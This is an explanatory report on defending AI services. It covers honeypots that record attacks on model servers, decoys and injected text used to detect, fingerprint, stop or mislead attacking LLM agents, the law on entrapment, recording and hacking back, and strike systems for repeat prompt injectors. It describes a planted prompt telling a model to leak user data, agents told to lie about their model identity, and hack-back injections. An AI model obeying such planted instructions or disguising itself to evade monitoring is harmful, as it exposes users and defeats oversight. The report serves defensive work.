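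InferD imitates LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to models. Three addresses sent this imitation 601 requests carrying code to collect passwords and cloud keys. On a real server, the code would have returned these credentials in an ordinary reply, so a monitor that only looks for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have missed the theft.

Other attackers tried to change the model itself. Elzer and colleagues recorded 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an official one, and 27 requests with text asking for a bitcoin donation. Another request would have added an instruction to every later prompt, telling the model to leak user data. This would be prompt injection, but a detector that checks only user messages and retrieved documents would miss it because the text would come from the server's own settings. Operators should require a login for any change to a model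 or its prompt template, and log every change.

An operator can't use any of these figures as the attack rate for its own product. A honeypot has no refunds to claim and no customer data to steal, so people who want those things have no reason to visit it. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect injection, but Ollure doesn't read the web pages or email that could carry it. Nobody used InferD's honeytokens, and Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that such tokens only work once they circulate where thieves can find them. Traffic also depends on where the honeypot is hosted. The basic version of Ollure received 156,169 requests in a commercial cloud and 47,134 on a university network.

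An operator can still use the traffic by adding the recorded prompts to a detector's test set and checking whether an address that visited the honeypot also appears in the product's own log. A match is only weak evidence, because cloud addresses are reassigned to new users. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, since no single Ollure honeypot received visits from more than about half of the addresses that visited the four. The speed of the first visits is also a good reason for an operator to check that none of its real model servers accept requests without a login.

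### Recognising attackers that are language models

A honeypot can use prompt injection against its visitors. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up servers that appeared to accept remote logins and put instructions for language models in the welcome message, the output of common commands and some files. The instructions were to run an unusual command before continuing. An ordinary attack program follows its script and ignores such text. If a visitor complied, the server then prompted it for its original instructions.

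A person could read the text and comply too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. In their tests, agents built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary attack programs are just as fast, so a quick reply points to an agent only if the visitor also followed the instruction. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* describes a similar test that asks a question about everyday knowledge, such as what sound cats make.

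Over about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts and found eight possible agents. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and obeyed the first instruction, but didn't reveal its own instructions. Another often took more than ten seconds to respond and was probably a person.

A single attacker can make thousands of attempts, so these numbers don't mean that one attacker in a million was an agent. The count also misses any agent that ignored the instructions. The time limit suited the agents Reworr and Volkov tested in 2024, but an agent that reasons for ten seconds before each command would look like a person.

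Newer models often reject such instructions, and the instructions can reveal that the server is a honeypot. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses honeypots that require visitors to supply information in exchange for something useful. One fake server offers access keys. To connect, an agent must name the model it uses, and to get the keys it must then write several short texts, such as a risk assessment. Software compares how often short sequences of letters occur in these texts and in samples from known models.

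The researchers also tried to identify the harness, the software that runs the model's tools. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so a login attempt with a shortened password suggests which harness the agent is using. In another test, the server leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records whether and when the harness times out.

Pasquini and colleagues had agents built on 15 models attack their honeypots. The table shows how often each method identified the right model when given writing samples from the same mix of harnesses and tasks.

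| Honeypot | Name the agent gave | Writing style | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change-request desk | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Remote login server | 84% | Not tested | Not tested |

The software skips a list of retired models' names because agents often gave one of these first, so taking the first name would have been less accurate. In a separate experiment with four harnesses, the software identified the correct harness in 92% of runs.

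An attacker can defeat the first method by telling the agent to lie. In tests on six models, this reduced accuracy based on the stated name from 95% to 8%. Accuracy with both methods combined fell just as far, because the software checks writing style only if the agent gives no plausible name. Writing style alone still identified 77% of the lying agents, compared with 81% without the instruction to lie. An operator should therefore look at the two results separately and treat a mismatch as a possible sign of a false name.

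All these attacks were simulations, and real attackers may use models for which the software has no writing samples. A correct result identifies the attacker's software but not the person using it. It can still help an operator notice that several attacks used the same unusual combination, and choose which agents to test its defences with. Some attacking agents can recognise decoys and avoid them.

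### Stopping or slowing an attacking agent

Other decoys are meant to stop the agent or waste its time. How effective they look depends on the control group. A decoy can look very effective when the control is a server with an open security flaw, even if fixing the flaw would have worked just as well.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) described an early system called Mantis. It adds fake services that are easy to break into, such as a file server that needs no password. Once an agent breaks in, the service's reply contains hidden instructions that either send the agent through an endless maze of folders or lead it to give the defender control of the attacker's machine. Striking back this way raises legal problems, which the next section covers.

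Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of the main test runs, against agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attackers succeeded in fewer than 3% of these runs, compared with 134 of 150 (89%) without Mantis. The runs with and without Mantis used the same vulnerable machines, and no runs tested machines with the flaws fixed. The result is two years old, and developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions.

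Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, tried to make attacking agents refuse to continue. For *Context Bombs* (2026), it gave agents a low-level login to an Amazon cloud account that had ten possible attack paths, and told them to do as much as they could without destroying anything. Some runs included one fake secret containing text on a subject that the model or its provider tends to block. Text about dangerous biology worked best against the Western models, and text about Chinese politics worked best against models from Chinese providers.

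Tracebit scored 152 runs across five models. Agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of clean runs and 15% of runs with the decoy text. The share that gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. The clean runs had the same security flaws but no decoy of any kind, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the text from that of the fake secret, although an ordinary fake secret would rarely make a model stop. It also doesn't show whether the text would add any protection in a system without those flaws.

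Tracebit hasn't tested the method on models stripped of their safety training, which may not refuse at all. The text could also stop the operator's own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing a subject that mainly affects other providers' models, and putting the secret where the operator's agents are unlikely to come across it during normal tasks.

The control group in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) did have ordinary decoys. This larger experiment covered 773 runs, seven models and nine kinds of misleading material, including a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. Agents facing all nine kinds reached at least one objective in 13 of 70 runs, down from 70 of 71. Tracebit excluded runs in which the model refused or its provider blocked it, so refusals alone can't explain the fall. Again, no group had the flaws fixed.

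Astra, an OpenAI model, still succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs with all nine techniques. Its average run took 81 minutes instead of 9, and the average model bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77. The delay could give a security team time to respond, but only if someone acts on the alerts. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) includes the comparison that the other experiments lack. The target was a small test service that held invented records and had a debugging page revealing a working key. An agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model tried to export the records 20 times under each of three conditions.

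| Debugging page | Exports that succeeded | Runs in which the service blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a decoy key, and using it blocks the client | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the page stopped every export, so the decoy had none left to prevent. It added detection and an automatic 15-minute block on the attacker. The service had only one planted flaw, and Ghifiardi knew where it was. Real systems have flaws that nobody has found yet, so a decoy might still prevent some attacks there by blocking an agent before it reaches one.

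Where decoys are placed also matters. In an earlier trial, an agent ignored decoys beside the debugging page, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. In another trial, a legitimate agent chose a decoy key over the correct key it already had and lost access, so Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible blocks.

Automatic blocking can be fast and precise. In a cloud test, an attacker logged in to a honeypot, and the service refused the attacker's next export within about 0.3 seconds. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. But the system identified clients by network address, so a block could also affect innocent people who share the attacker's address.

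*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested decoys against attacks that exploit flaws the defender didn't know about. Before an attack, a language model reads the application's code and plans where to put decoys. When a visitor touches a decoy or attacks a part of the application marked as risky in the plan, the system sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

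With decoys in place, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 5 of 40 tasks, down from 26 without them. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, went from 20 of 40 to none, though nine of the 40 defended tasks had no valid run. ARTEX's attack still worked in about half of the defended runs, but only on the decoy copy of the application. The control group had the same flaws but no decoys. No group had the flaws fixed, but this matters less here because an operator can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

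Planning the decoys cost a little over $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. The system also has to recognise the attacker before a working attack reaches the real application. In a real deployment, it would have to identify visitors by session or address, and an attacker who changed identity would start again as an unknown visitor.

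## What the law says about decoys

A private company's use of a decoy almost never counts as entrapment, though operators often ask whether it does because a decoy deceives whoever touches it. The bigger legal risks are recording people who did nothing wrong, letting an attacker use a decoy against someone else, and striking back at the attacker's computer. None of the court cases below involved a language model, so predicting how courts would apply them to agents is partly guesswork.

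### Entrapment

Entrapment is chiefly a defence against criminal prosecution and doesn't give an attacker grounds to sue the owner of a decoy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Entrapment*, an archived guide for prosecutors, lists two elements under federal law: the government induced the crime, and the defendant was not already inclined to commit it. Inducement requires at least persuasion or mild coercion, appeals to sympathy or friendship, or extraordinary promises, so trickery alone doesn't qualify.

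The Ninth Circuit's *Entrapment*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, says that agents may give someone already inclined to commit a crime the opportunity to commit it. A thief who finds a fake password in a file and tries it would therefore have a weak entrapment defence, even if the police had planted the password.

If a private company planted the password, an entrapment defence normally fails. In 1986, the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim of a defendant named Goodacre because he couldn't show that the man who allegedly induced him worked for the government. State courts apply various tests, as *Honeypots* notes, but the federal rule is well settled.

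In Europe, the question is usually whether the defendant had a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU country. In *Shannon v. the United Kingdom* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which a tabloid journalist posing as a sheikh recorded an actor agreeing to supply drugs and gave the recordings to the police. The court distinguished this from entrapment by the state because the police had not known about the operation beforehand. It found the trial fair but accepted that evidence from private entrapment could make a trial unfair in some circumstances. An operator that may want to use its records in court should therefore let attackers act on their own initiative.

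The rules are stricter when police run the decoy. In *Case of Helme v. Estonia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the first time on alleged entrapment that took place entirely online. Police had heard that adults were making sexual approaches to children on a chat site, so an officer joined it posing as a 12-year-old girl. Helme started every conversation and raised the sexual topics himself. The court found no entrapment, although the police had not suspected him beforehand. It was enough that they had grounds to suspect crimes in one particular chatroom and that the officer stayed essentially passive.

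The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which police had advertised for help in obtaining passports. When a man replied, an undercover agent kept pursuing him and promised him money, which counted as incitement. A police honeypot that waits for attackers is more like the chatroom, but an officer who offered hackers money to attack a server would be closer to the passport case.

It is less clear whether police may run a decoy on a large public chatbot without suspecting anyone in particular. The judgment relied partly on how hard it is for children to report such crimes, whereas a company can report an attack more easily. Two of the judges, one of them dissenting, also warned about fishing expeditions.

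Handing over logs after an attack doesn't make a company an agent of the police. But if police ask the company to keep a decoy running, change the bait or target a suspect, a defendant could argue that it was acting for the state. The company should get legal advice before agreeing, and keep a record of who decided to set up the decoy and why.

### Recording what visitors do

US operators mainly have to consider the federal Wiretap Act, whose central section is the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). Violators can face up to five years in prison and civil lawsuits. The act lets a party to a conversation record it, which usually covers an operator whose decoy receives the messages.

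Pretending to be someone else doesn't remove this protection. A 2009 manual from the U.S. Department of Justice cites a case in which an officer answered a suspect's phone, pretended to be the suspect and still counted as a party to the call. However, an operator that records an attacker in order to break into the attacker's computer may lose the protection, because that purpose is unlawful.

The operator may not be a party to the communications if attackers use its honeypot to talk to each other or reach someone else's server. It would then need another exception, such as the provider exception for companies protecting their service, rights or property.

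A company that monitors its real mail server can point to customers and data it needs to protect. A standalone honeypot has neither, and its owner set it up to be attacked. The owner could still argue that the machine is its property and that studying attacks helps protect its real systems, but this argument is less certain to succeed. *Conducting Cybersecurity Research Legally and Ethically*, Burstein's 2008 review of US law, cites an earlier analysis which found that placing honeypots within production systems best reduces the risk under communications privacy laws. Decoy tools and honeytokens inside a working application therefore carry less legal risk than a standalone honeypot. Blocking a honeypot's outgoing connections also helps, because visitors can't use it to contact anyone else.

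The provider exception also has limits when police are involved. In McClelland v. McGrath (1998), a kidnapping suspect sued officers who had asked a phone company to listen to his calls on a cloned mobile phone. A federal court in Illinois let the claim proceed because the exception covers a company protecting itself, not one monitoring calls for the police.

Police can use a separate exception for computer trespassers, which has four conditions:

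- The owner or operator of the computer authorises the interception.
- The person intercepting is lawfully engaged in an investigation.
- That person has reasonable grounds to believe the messages will be relevant to it.
- The interception captures only messages to or from the trespasser.

This exception covers only people acting "under color of law", which generally means at the government's direction, so a company can't use it for its own monitoring. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a trespasser must also have accessed the computer without authorisation, and the owner must not know of an existing contract giving that person access to any part of it. A paying customer who attacks a chatbot is probably not a trespasser, and neither is a stranger who merely types into a chatbot open to everyone.

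Consent can also justify monitoring. According to the Justice Department's manual, people consent to monitoring if they use a network after seeing a notice that using it means consenting. Consent must be actual, so a banner that the visitor never saw may not count. It is unclear whether an attacker has consented if only their agent read the banner. Stricter state laws may require everyone's consent.

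EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to make it a crime to intercept non-public data transmissions intentionally and without right. This should not normally cover recording messages sent to one's own decoy, but it might cover recording traffic between other people.

### Attackers' personal data

Attackers have data protection rights. Sokol, Míšek and Husák (2017) analysed honeypots under EU law in *Honeypots and honeynets: issues of privacy*, after the GDPR was adopted but before it applied. They treated IP addresses as personal data and regarded the operator's legitimate interests as the most suitable legal basis. The operator has to define the honeypot's purpose in advance, such as protecting its own network or supporting research into attacks, and collect only the data needed for that purpose. Publication requires more care, because readers don't need an attacker's address to understand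 the attack.

Later law supports most of this analysis. In Breyer, the 2016 case about website visitors' IP addresses, the Court of Justice noted that a website operator may be able to identify a visitor through the authorities after a cyberattack. This reasoning applies particularly well to honeypots. The IP address a honeypot records may also belong to an innocent person whose computer the attacker has hijacked.

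EDPS v SRB, the 2025 ruling on pseudonymised data, makes it easier to share records with a security company that can't identify anyone from them. It gives less support for publishing raw IP addresses, because internet providers who read them can match them to customers. Publishing counts by country or network is safer. Attack text also needs checking, because attackers sometimes paste in data stolen from other victims.

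The GDPR also restricts the use of data about criminal offences. It is unclear how far this applies to unproven suspicions, but a public list of "hackers" with their IP addresses would be much riskier than a private security log.

Another ruling, issued by the Court of Justice in December 2025, makes notice harder to avoid. The case concerned ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wore body cameras. The court held that the cameras collected data directly from passengers, who therefore had to receive some information immediately. The GDPR's exception for disproportionate effort covers only data obtained from other sources. By the same reasoning, a honeypot collects data directly from its visitors, so its operator should display a notice wherever the service allows one.

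### When a decoy harms someone else

An attacker may use a honeypot to send spam or attack another company. The Honeynet Project (2003), which uses decoys to study attackers, warned that any organisation may be liable if someone uses its network to harm others. In the US, this liability falls mainly under state civil law. The group cited a 1930s case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs' owners were liable for not carrying working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs had them. Similarly, a honeypot operator that omits a simple firewall rule can't excuse the omission by saying that others omit it too.

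Burstein was less sure that a victim would win. The victim would have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm. It was an open question whether operators of security test systems owe other internet users such a duty. But an operator that knowingly lets its machine join an attack is in a much worse position than one whose safeguards fail. If a honeypot runs a real model, its operator should also stop visitors from using it to write phishing emails.

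A honeypot that accepts uploads may also receive child sexual abuse images, which it is a crime to knowingly possess in the US. Burstein describes a narrow defence for someone who has fewer than three images, reports them to the police and destroys them. A honeypot that doesn't need files should refuse them. If such material arrives anyway, the operator should contact a lawyer immediately.

Bait should never contain real personal data. Planting a real customer's record invites someone to steal it and will be hard to justify under the GDPR. If the record leaks, the operator may have to report a breach. Invented data needs checking too, since a made-up phone number may belong to someone. Burstein warned that fake bank or card details carrying a real brand could also raise trademark problems.

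Innocent people can reach decoys as well. *Honeypot refresher* is a 2020 discussion at ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. In it, a participant said that lawyers advising on a proposed honeypot worried it would draw sensitive traffic from people's systems onto the internet without their consent. A fake model server could cause the same problem if it used a web address that a company's software contacts by mistake.

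If a search engine's crawler indexes a fake chatbot, ordinary people may find it and ask about their bookings or health. The operator can ask search engines not to list the page, avoid names that resemble a real service, and quickly delete clearly innocent conversations. The operator should not treat a crawler's visit as an attack.

### Striking back

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation. It also prohibits knowingly sending "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage includes making data or a system unavailable. The EU's Directive 2013/40 covers similar conduct, including illegal access, serious interference with a system, and deleting or altering data. Member states write their own offences, so details vary.

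| Response | CFAA | Directive 2013/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert when someone touches a decoy | Lawful | Lawful |
| Serve text that makes an attacking agent stop | Probably lawful, but untested | Probably lawful, but depends on national law |
| Make code or commands run on the attacker's machine | Very likely illegal | Very likely illegal |

A passive alert records an event on the operator's own system, so it involves no access to anyone else's. A decoy document that notifies the operator when someone opens it is slightly more intrusive because it reveals the reader's network address, and it should do nothing beyond that.

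Tracebit's context bombs, the texts that make some agents refuse to continue, are harder to classify. The operator leaves the text on its own server, the attacker's agent fetches it, and the attacker's computer keeps working. But a prosecutor could argue that the operator sent information intending to make a program unavailable. Burstein discussed a similar case, in which a researcher sends a crafted message to crash the software controlling a network of hijacked computers. He thought the researcher had a stronger argument for authorisation if the message used a channel the attacker had set up to receive messages. The same argument arguably applies to context bombs, because the attacker's agent requests the file.

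The argument is weaker if the text is meant to crash the agent's computer or run up a large bill. The attacker may be using a stolen account, so the bill could go to another victim.

Mantis can lead an attacking agent to give the defender control of its machine. This is much more clearly unlawful, because the defender would be causing commands to run on a computer it has no permission to use. The agent types the commands, but that is unlikely to matter because the CFAA covers causing their transmission. Burstein noted that attacking a server isn't lawful just because the server is used for malicious purposes. The machine may also belong to someone the attacker has hacked.

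The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence activity but has no self-defence exception for companies. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed some private hacking back, but neither became law. Under the EU directive, access is an offence only if it infringes a security measure, and a defender might argue that the agent itself gave them access. The directive's rules on altering data and interfering with systems don't have that condition. National rules on self-defence or necessity might help in an emergency, but an operator shouldn't design a product that relies on them.

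### Three decoys

A canary string in a system prompt is the easiest case. The hotel booking company described earlier puts one in its support agent's prompt. The company is a party to the conversation, so federal wiretap law normally lets it search the agent's answers for the string, and the search does nothing to the user's computer. A record linking the string to a guest's session is personal data, even though the random string alone is not, so the company needs the same legal basis, notice and deletion rules for that record as for its other security logs.

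Suppose a company sets up a decoy by publishing a fake assistant for hotel staff on a public page. The company can normally record the messages because it is a party to the chat, subject to state law. But anyone may open the page, so a visitor who asks an odd question has probably committed no crime. Some visitors will be real hotel staff who reached the page by mistake and typed in a guest's details. The company should display a notice before the first message, delete conversations with them and never ask for real passwords. If a real model answers, the EU's AI Act may also require the company to tell visitors that they are talking to an AI system.

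A decoy can try to extract an attacker's instructions by asking a visiting agent to repeat them, as Reworr and Volkov's honeypots did. The operator can argue that it only asked a question, which the agent could have refused to answer. An attacker could argue that the operator tricked a program into disclosing information from a computer the operator had no right to access. Neither the CFAA nor the directive clearly resolves this.

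The operator's legal position is better if it asks only for text already in the agent's context. Telling the agent to open files or collect passwords on its own machine looks much more like unauthorised access. A command that an agent types while logged in to a honeypot normally runs on the honeypot, so it carries far less legal risk than one that runs on the agent's own computer. The extracted instructions may name the attacker's targets, so the operator should store the instructions securely and consider warning the people named.

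### Researchers and notices

Security researchers will also set off decoys. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, meaning work done to find or fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. This policy doesn't prevent civil lawsuits or state prosecutions. Legal protection for researchers varies across the EU. Belgium, for example, protects those who follow certain rules, including reporting flaws promptly and doing no more than necessary to demonstrate them.

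An operator can reduce the uncertainty by publishing a policy that authorises testing within clear limits. The policy might allow prompt injection against the tester's own account, but require testers to stop and report any password or personal data they find. The operator can disclose that some of these may be decoys without identifying which. A researcher who copies a fake password into a report has complied with the policy, but one who uses it to log in may have exceeded its limits. Even then, the operator should ask for an explanation before calling the police.

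Researchers who run honeypots need legal advice too. Burstein found no research exception in the main US communications privacy laws, so an academic purpose doesn't by itself make recording lawful.

A notice to users can be honest without revealing where the decoys are. It could read, "We record conversations and tool activity. Security staff may read them to detect, investigate and study misuse." A linked page can give the other details that the GDPR requires and add that some security measures include test data or simulated features. The company doesn't need to publish the decoys' names, locations or triggers, but it shouldn't claim that every feature is genuine or that nobody reads the conversations.

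## Tracking and sanctioning repeat offenders

Some attackers keep trying until an injection works. An operator can slow down or block them, but it has to know which attempts were real attacks and which came from the same person. A mistake about either can lead it to ban an innocent customer.

An indirect injection must not count against the user whose agent read it. In the hotel example, giving each account holder a strike would have punished the guests and left the page online.

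Software can apply most of this rule by giving strikes only for text labeled in the log as the user's own. Pasted text is an exception, because a guest who copies a suspicious email into the chat and asks whether it is genuine has sent the injection through the user channel without writing it. An analyst therefore needs to read the surrounding message before confirming a strike. A decoy hit alone isn't enough for a strike, because the agent may have been following instructions someone else wrote.

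OpenAI has a system that pauses or ends a conversation with its Astra models if the agent may have misread its instructions, for example when transferring sensitive data. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to compare the agent's actions with what they asked for, and explains how companies can receive alerts on their own servers. The system doesn't treat the user as the suspect, and the article mentions no penalty for them. The system isn't specific to prompt injection, but an operator could respond similarly to an indirect injection.

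### Linking attempts to one person

| Link | What it can connect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Messages sent from one login | A thief may be using it, and an attacker can open another |
| Device | Accounts used in the same browser or on the same phone | Families and libraries share devices; attackers clear cookies or switch browsers |
| Payment method | Accounts that one card pays for | Colleagues share company cards, thieves use stolen ones, and free users may have none |
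| Network address | Sessions from one connection | An office or mobile network can put thousands of people behind one address, and attackers change addresses cheaply |

If 400 employees share an office network address and one of them attacks a chatbot, blocking the address shuts out the other 399, while the attacker can continue on a phone. A network address is good enough for slowing a burst of requests but not for giving someone a strike. Before extending a suspension to a second account, the operator should have at least two links between the accounts, such as the same payment card and the same device. A couple may share both, so an analyst should also compare the messages sent from each account.

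Stolen accounts need a different response. If an account used for two years to ask about bookings is suddenly used to probe the agent from a new device, the operator should end its sessions, require a new password and cancel any strikes issued since the theft. OpenAI also treats restrictions for suspected unauthorised access separately from safety suspensions.

Attackers can also steal an API key, the code that a company's software uses to call a model. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a company reported losing its account although it had used the API only for three small website demos. It suspected a stolen key, and its appeal failed. Outsiders can't verify the company's story. Using a separate key for each application would at least show which key an attacker had used.

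The easiest way around a suspension is to open a new account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends generally requiring users to log in, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. These requirements make new accounts harder for an attacker to open, but they also give the operator more personal data to protect, and a card requirement excludes people who don't have one. The hotel company could instead let anyone open an account but have staff approve any refund requested through the agent from a new account.

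### Hashed email addresses

An operator may have to send a model provider some identifier for each user. OpenAI suggests hashing the username or email address "in order to avoid sending us any identifying information". A plain hash doesn't achieve this, because anyone who has it can hash guessed email addresses and look for a match. A modern graphics card can compute billions of common hashes per second, so checking a leaked list of a billion addresses would take about a second.

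The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns companies not to describe hashed identifiers as anonymous. It alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would recover the addresses and learn who was seeking therapy.

A keyed hash prevents guessing by outsiders:

identifier = HMAC(secret key, internal user ID)

HMAC is a standard way to compute a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without the secret key. *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Stibbe, calls keyed hashes stronger than simple ones for this reason. The operator should store the key apart from the user database.

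An internal ID is better for tracking than an email address because it stays the same when a user changes their email. Using a different key for each vendor stops vendors from comparing their records. Changing a key gives every user a new identifier, which disconnects them from past strikes and blocks unless the operator can match the old identifiers to the new ones.

The identifier is still personal data for the operator. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the European Data Protection Board's 2025 guidelines treat such data as personal even if someone else holds the information needed to identify people. The Court of Justice's later ruling in EDPS v SRB makes it less certain that the data is personal for a vendor with no realistic way to identify anyone.

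### The arithmetic of three strikes

Suppose an operator suspends any account that gets three flags in a month. An innocent user sends 200 prompts, and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate. If errors are independent, the chances of zero, one and two flags are 13.4%, 27.1% and 27.2%:

chance of three or more = 1 − 0.134 − 0.271 − 0.272 = 0.323

About 32% of such users would lose their accounts in the first month. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that share would fall to about 0.1%.

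Even this rate can be too high. Among 50,000 innocent users, a rate of roughly 0.1% means about 57 wrongful suspensions a month. If the service also has 50 attackers and the rule catches all of them, more than half of the suspended accounts belong to innocent people.

An innocent user's risk of suspension depends heavily on when strikes expire. At the 0.1% rate, an innocent user who sends 2,400 prompts in a year has about a 1.4% chance of reaching three strikes and being suspended that year if strikes reset each month, and a 43% chance if they never expire.

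These figures assume that every user is equally likely to trigger a false alarm, but detectors make many more mistakes on some people's prompts, such as those about security. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 users work in security, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of their prompts but only 0.05% of everyone else's. The average false alarm rate is still about 0.1%, but the rule now suspends about 500 innocent users instead of 57, including nearly all of the 500 security workers.

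Harmless users can also collect strikes because of the language they write in. ProtectAI v2 flagged nearly all harmless Kurdish inputs, so someone writing in Kurdish would reach three strikes after three or four messages. An operator can look for such problems by comparing flag and suspension rates across languages and types of use, since an average for the whole service hides them.

Resent messages and automatic retries also violate the independence assumption, so the operator should count near-identical messages as one event when giving strikes. Many variations of a confirmed attack, however, are evidence of persistence.

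### Counts, rates and weighted evidence

| Method | How it treats a user's flags | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Adds them up | Punishes people who use the service heavily |
| Rate | Divides them by the number of messages | Attackers can lower it with harmless messages |
| Decaying score | Gives older flags less weight | Heavy users can still build up a high score |
| Weighted evidence | Gives serious, confirmed acts more weight | Someone has to choose and check the weights |

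In a decaying score with a half-life of 30 days, a flag counts as 1 on the first day, 0.5 after 30 days and 0.25 after 60. Three flags on the same day score 3, while three flags spaced 30 days apart score 1.75 on the day of the third. But an innocent user who gets two false flags every month will have an average score of about 2.9, and a threshold of 3 would soon suspend them. Decay reduces the weight of old flags, but it doesn't make up for a poor detector.

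An operator can also look at only the most suspicious messages in a user's history, which limits the effect of harmless ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that this raised the AUROC for one model to 0.86, from 0.71 when each prompt was judged alone. The study tested harmful biology and cybersecurity requests, not prompt injection, and assumed that each user keeps the same account.

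Weighting the evidence is the best way to decide what to do about an account. A detector flag on its own might count as 0, an attempt confirmed by an analyst as 1, and a confirmed attempt to move money as 5. These weights are judgements until the operator compares them with past cases.

Three flags can still be a useful trigger for review. At a 0.1% false-positive rate with independent errors, the 57 innocent accounts would have about 175 flags in total. Three analysts who each review 60 items a day could read these in a day. At 1%, they would have to review about 59,000 flags from 16,000 innocent accounts, which would take more than 300 working days. At that rate, the operator would have to improve the detector or raise its threshold before using the three-flag rule.

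### OpenAI's safety identifiers

OpenAI lets developers attach a safety identifier, a stable string for each end user, to every request. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* explains that this identifier replaces an older "user" field. OpenAI recommends it but doesn't require it. Developers can send a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, though a blocked visitor may get a new ID by starting another session.

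OpenAI's general guidance describes a classifier that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

With safety identifiers, OpenAI can act against a single user. It may first delay that user's answers while it runs extra checks. If a check fails, the user receives no answer. In a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier completely. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of an extra check doesn't in itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

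The rules for cybersecurity differ in several ways, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes:

| | General guidance | Cybersecurity guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Current focus | Suspicious biology or chemistry | Suspicious cybersecurity activity on certain models |
| Action against one user | Block that OpenAI "cannot currently unblock" | Temporary loss of access, after human review and warnings |
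| Action against the organisation | Loss of access if violations continue after a warning | Temporary loss of access, possibly for everyone if the organisation sends no identifiers |
| Meaning of "seven days" | Usual time before the organisation loses access | Apparently the length of the restriction |
| Appeal | No route given for a blocked identifier | Through support, for access before the seven days end |

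OpenAI says its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. For customers with zero data retention, it also checks individual requests and may stop an answer partway.

The permanent block is the hardest part to defend because an operator can't restore a customer's access under the same identifier, even if it finds that the customer did nothing wrong. Giving the customer a new identifier might work technically, but OpenAI asks operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the operator should contact OpenAI first.

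ChatGPT users can appeal through a link in the warning or suspension email, or through a form, but the reply may not explain the warning. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another forum post, a developer building ordinary business software complained that OpenAI's reply identified neither the prompt nor the rule behind a warning. The developer didn't know what to change. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but a warning that doesn't identify the problem can't help an honest user avoid it.

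OpenAI enforces its own usage policies, which cover much more than prompt injection. It lists attempts to bypass safeguards as grounds for a warning, but its checks for dangerous biology may flag a biologist with an honest question and may miss a customer who talks a shop's assistant into an excessive refund. An operator therefore needs its own records and sanctions, and should send user identifiers to OpenAI mainly so that one user's conduct doesn't affect everyone else.

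The risk is similar when requests pass through an intermediary. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers, warns that all of a developer's end users share one identity if the developer sends no user identifiers. If a provider blocks one user, the block can then affect the whole account.

### What other providers publish

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists prompt injection as an example of misuse. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict repeat offenders' access to its AI products or to their whole Google account. Someone who loses a Google account may also lose their email and photos, so wrongly restricting an account can do far more harm than wrongly banning someone from one chatbot.

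Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists four steps for dealing with developers: contacting them, limiting their usage, temporarily suspending their access, and closing their accounts as a last resort. Authorised staff may review flagged text, and developers can appeal a suspension or closure.

Microsoft considers how often and how severely a customer's prompts and answers are flagged, and its staff may review the flagged material before it notifies the customer. Microsoft usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending access, except in severe or recurring cases. It has also offered customers a report that scores potentially abusive end users, based on user identifiers the customer sends. Microsoft leaves the response to the customer, which knows its users better than Microsoft does but may treat the score as proof of abuse.

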